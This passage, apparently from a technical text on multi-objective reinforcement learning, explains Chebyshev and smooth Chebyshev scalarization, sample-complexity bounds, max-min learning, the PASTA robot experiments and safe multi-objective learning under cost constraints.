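Qiu and colleagues prove that the mixture's Chebyshev score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after about $H^4 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps per episode. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this bound. In Deep Sea Treasure, with 60 cells, four moves and episodes of 19 steps, $H^4 S^2 A$ is about 1.9 billion, even before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$. The bound gives little practical guidance because it covers the worst case, and a real run might need far fewer rounds.

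TchRL must explore again whenever the user changes the weights. A second version explores only once, before the user chooses any weights. During exploration, the agent's reward is its uncertainty about rewards and transitions, which leads it to the parts of the environment it knows least about. Afterwards, it can use the stored data to compute a policy for any weights by repeating the three updates on its estimated model.

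The bound for this exploration is $H^6 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$ episodes, while TchRL needs roughly $n H^4 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$ episodes for each set of weights when there are $n$ objectives. Going by the bounds alone, exploring once saves episodes if the user wants more than about $H^2/n$ policies. For Deep Sea Treasure, that is about 180 policies, although the constants left out of the bounds could change this number considerably.

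### Restricted to randomized policies

Both algorithms work only for randomized policies, because they return mixtures and their proofs use a theorem that requires a convex set of options. Weighted sums can already find the whole front for randomized policies, so the algorithms' advantage is control over which point on a flat part of the front they return.

A user who wants a deterministic policy cannot simply take the best one from the mixture, because every main policy maximises a weighted sum. In Deep Sea Treasure, once the estimates are accurate, these policies all go to the nearest or farthest treasure, so the treasure of 50 never appears in the mixture.

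Max-min learning, which Park and colleagues studied in 2024, maximises the lowest of the objectives' average returns. It is a special case of the Chebyshev problem. With equal weights and a utopia point that has the same value $z$ on every objective, the largest shortfall is $z - \min_i V_i$, so minimising it maximises the lowest return.

The Chebyshev and max-min objectives can lead to very different policies if some objectives have higher attainable values than others. In the earlier example, the ideal point was (14, 6), and the equal-weight Chebyshev policy averaged (11, 3), which is 3 short on both objectives. Max-min learning would give (5, 5) by taking each action in state B half the time and always taking (0, 4) in state C. That suits a user who wants equal results, for instance because each objective is a different person's benefit, while (11, 3) suits a user who wants equal shortfalls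 from the ideal point.

### The smooth Chebyshev function

Another way to deal with the jumps is to round off the corner of the maximum. Xi Lin and colleagues proposed the smooth Chebyshev function for general multi-objective optimisation in 2024, and Qiu and colleagues adapted it to policies in the same year:

$$g_\mu(\mathbf{V}) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - V_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

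The exponential magnifies differences between the weighted shortfalls, so the largest contributes most to the sum. The logarithm then returns the sum to the original scale. The smoothing parameter $\mu$ must be positive. The result is never below the ordinary Chebyshev score and exceeds it by at most $\mu \log n$.

The arms worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) tied under the ordinary Chebyshev function with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a utopia point of (1, 1). Their weighted shortfalls are (0.18, 0.08) and (0.18, 0.03).

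| Function | Score of (0.8, 0.2) | Score of (0.8, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Chebyshev | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Smooth, $\mu = 0.01$ | 0.1800005 | 0.1800000 |
| Smooth, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.2113 | 0.2001 |

The smooth function breaks the tie because every objective contributes to the sum. If all weights are positive, improving any objective improves the score, so every policy with the best score is Pareto optimal. The ordinary function guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. But at $\mu = 0.01$ the two scores differ by less than a millionth, which is far too little for a learning agent to detect with noisy estimates. The augmented function has the same weakness when $\rho$ is very small.

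Smoothing also stops the jumps if $\mu$ is large enough. In the gradient, each objective's weight is $w_i$ times its share of the sum of exponentials. In the first bandit, with equal weights, $p = 0.49$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the shares are 0.515 and 0.485. The two objectives' effects nearly cancel, so the slope is −0.009 instead of −0.3, and the agent approaches $p = 1/2$ in smaller and smaller steps. With $\mu = 0.001$ and the same step size, the agent would still jump back and forth.

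### From a maximum to a weighted sum

As $\mu$ approaches zero, the smooth function becomes the ordinary Chebyshev function. For large $\mu$, it is approximately

$$g_\mu(\mathbf{V}) \approx \mu \log n + \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w_i\,(z_i - V_i)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the ranking is that of a weighted sum. The same bandit shows the transition. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the best mixture depends on $\mu$ as follows:

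| $\mu$ | Probability of the second arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.667 | (0.600, 0.400) |
| 0.01 | 0.678 | (0.607, 0.393) |
| 0.1 | 0.782 | (0.669, 0.331) |
| 0.29 or more | 1 | (0.800, 0.200) |

Qiu and colleagues prove that for randomized policies, the smooth function can reach every Pareto optimal policy at any positive $\mu$. However, choosing a policy through the weights becomes harder as $\mu$ grows, which makes this result less useful. At $\mu = 1$, every policy that mixes the two arms requires a weight on reward 1 between about 0.435 and 0.565. Under the ordinary Chebyshev function, these policies are spread evenly over all weights from 0 to 1.

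For deterministic policies, the guarantee holds only when $\mu$ is below a threshold that depends on the problem. In Deep Sea Treasure with the original units and a utopia point of (0, 125), the weights from Bowman's proof for the treasure of 50 are 0.843 on time and 0.157 on treasure. With $\mu = 1$, these weights select that treasure. With $\mu = 10$, they select the farthest treasure, although a time weight of 0.87 still selects the treasure of 50. With $\mu = 100$, no weights select it. The user would have to know the front to calculate the threshold, which also changes with the units of the objectives.

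The smooth function also fits into TchRL with a small change to the update of $\mathbf{q}$. Planning from stored data then takes on the order of $1/(\mu\varepsilon)$ iterations instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best ordinary Chebyshev score by the paper's recipe means setting $\mu$ to about $\varepsilon/(2\log n)$, which brings the number of iterations back to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The amount of exploration needed is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ in either case.

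### Adaptive smoothing for robots

The best $\mu$ may change during training as the agent's policy and the scale of its returns change. PASTA, the method in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, therefore adjusts $\mu$ automatically. By default, $\mu$ falls steadily from 10 to 0.05. PASTA also measures how often the gradients of two objectives conflict, meaning a step that helps one would hurt the other. If more than 40% of the pairs conflict, $\mu$ rises again, which makes the function more like a weighted sum until the conflict subsides. A moving average keeps these changes gradual.

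PASTA also uses an existing technique called gradient projection to alter conflicting gradients directly. Suppose the gradients for two objectives are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Following the first would hurt the second objective, so the method removes the conflicting part, leaving (0.5, 0.5). To first order, a step in this direction leaves the second objective unchanged.

In the main test, a wheeled robot searches for hidden objects while trying to explore widely and stay out of an exposed central area. The comparison averages hypervolumes over eight sets of weights, with five training runs each, and every method uses PPO as its underlying algorithm. Further experiments remove or change parts of PASTA to see which ones matter.

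| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, $\mu = 0.01$ | 0.125 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, $\mu = 1$ | 0.187 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, $\mu = 10$ | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |
| PASTA without the conflict signal | 0.295 |
| PASTA with $\mu$ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| PASTA without gradient projection | 0.187 |

The first five rows support the claim that the ordinary Chebyshev function is hard to train on. They also show that smoothing helped only by making the function more like a weighted sum. The results show no sign of an advantage from reaching non-convex parts of the front.

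PASTA did much better than all of these. Removing gradient projection eliminated the entire gain, while fixing $\mu$ at 5 or ignoring conflicts when setting it made almost no difference, so adaptive smoothing doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers argue that adaptation makes the method more reliable, since $\mu = 5$ gave the worst results of all the settings for some sets of weights. Adaptation also saves the user from searching for a good value of $\mu$.

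A more basic problem with treating PASTA as evidence for the smooth Chebyshev function is that the published algorithm updates the policy by adding up the projected gradients of all the objectives. The smooth Chebyshev weights affect only how much each objective counts when a second network learns to predict returns. Applying these weights to the policy update as well reduced the hypervolume to 0.270.

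Hypervolume is a questionable measure here too. The researchers calculated it separately for each set of weights, and it doesn't show whether a policy suits the weights it was trained for. PASTA also had higher hypervolumes on four simulated walking and running robots and on two tasks with small drones, but the same reservations apply.

### A comparison of scoring functions

Jiang and colleagues tested their agents, which take the user's weights as an input, on an allocation problem loosely based on city planning. At each step, the agent can add or remove one unit of production, such as a food bank, and each unit uses up limited resources. The designers can create fronts that are non-convex or broken into separate pieces by choosing how production affects each objective.

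The paper tested several scoring functions during training, including the ordinary Chebyshev function, and reports that the smooth version gave the most robust hypervolumes on highly non-convex fronts. It gives no figures for this comparison, which would directly help show whether smoothing helps. Its detailed results compare whole algorithms, which differ in much more than the scoring function.

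The smooth function still leaves much of the problem unsolved. The smooth Chebyshev agent reached 100% of the ideal hypervolume on a simple convex problem, but averaged only 28% and 30% over five runs on two non-convex problems with sparse rewards. The three other algorithms did worse on those two problems, reaching at most 21% and 20%, although results on the first varied widely between runs.

The paper also introduces an ordering score, which measures whether the result on an objective improves as its weight increases. A score of 1 means it always does. On the first non-convex problem, the smooth Chebyshev agent scored 0.955 despite missing most of the front. Its policies therefore responded to the weights in the right direction, but many were poor. The agent often put resources into an objective without reaching the level at which doing so becomes worthwhile.

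These agents receive a score after every step, a practice that caused serious errors in earlier examples. It does less harm here because each score reflects the whole allocation so far. But training also rewards the agent for reaching a good allocation early, while the evaluation measures only the final allocation.

### Learning under safety constraints

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) combines the smooth Chebyshev function with limits that a user will not trade away, and requires the agent to respect them while it is still learning. Each limit applies to either the expected total cost of an episode or the expected cost at a particular step.

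Li and colleagues define both dominance and the utopia point using safe policies alone. Finding the ordinary Pareto front and then discarding its unsafe policies can miss safe policies that only unsafe ones dominate. Suppose the attainable results are (5, 5), (4, 4) and (6, 1), and only the first is unsafe. The ordinary front consists of (5, 5) and (6, 1), so discarding the unsafe policy leaves only (6, 1). But (4, 4) is also Pareto optimal among the safe policies, because only (5, 5) dominates it.

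Safe exploration is difficult because an agent must explore to learn which policies are safe. The CSTRL algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards, as TchRL does, but pessimistic estimates of costs. It also needs a starting policy that satisfies every limit by some margin, and it needs to know that policy's expected costs. For a self-driving car, the starting policy could be a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits.

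Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs satisfies the limits. After $T$ episodes, the smooth Chebyshev score of the final policy is within $O(1/\sqrt{T})$ of the best safe score. The algorithm averages the occupancy measures from all the episodes and converts the average into a single randomized policy, so the agent does not have to pick from a long list of policies, as it does with TchRL. A second version explores safely before the user states any weights, then plans for whatever weights the user chooses.

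If the costs of the starting policy are unknown, the agent can estimate them conservatively and still avoid violations. If no safe policy is known, the agent has to find one first. The total violation then stays below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes, but this may not be enough when a single violation means a crash.

The guarantee also covers only expected costs. If the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per trip, a policy that crashes once every ten trips satisfies it. A user who wants to limit the risk on each trip would need a different kind of constraint.

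As with TchRL, the theory covers only randomized policies, so weighted sums could also reach the whole safe front. Li and colleagues leave deterministic policies to future work.
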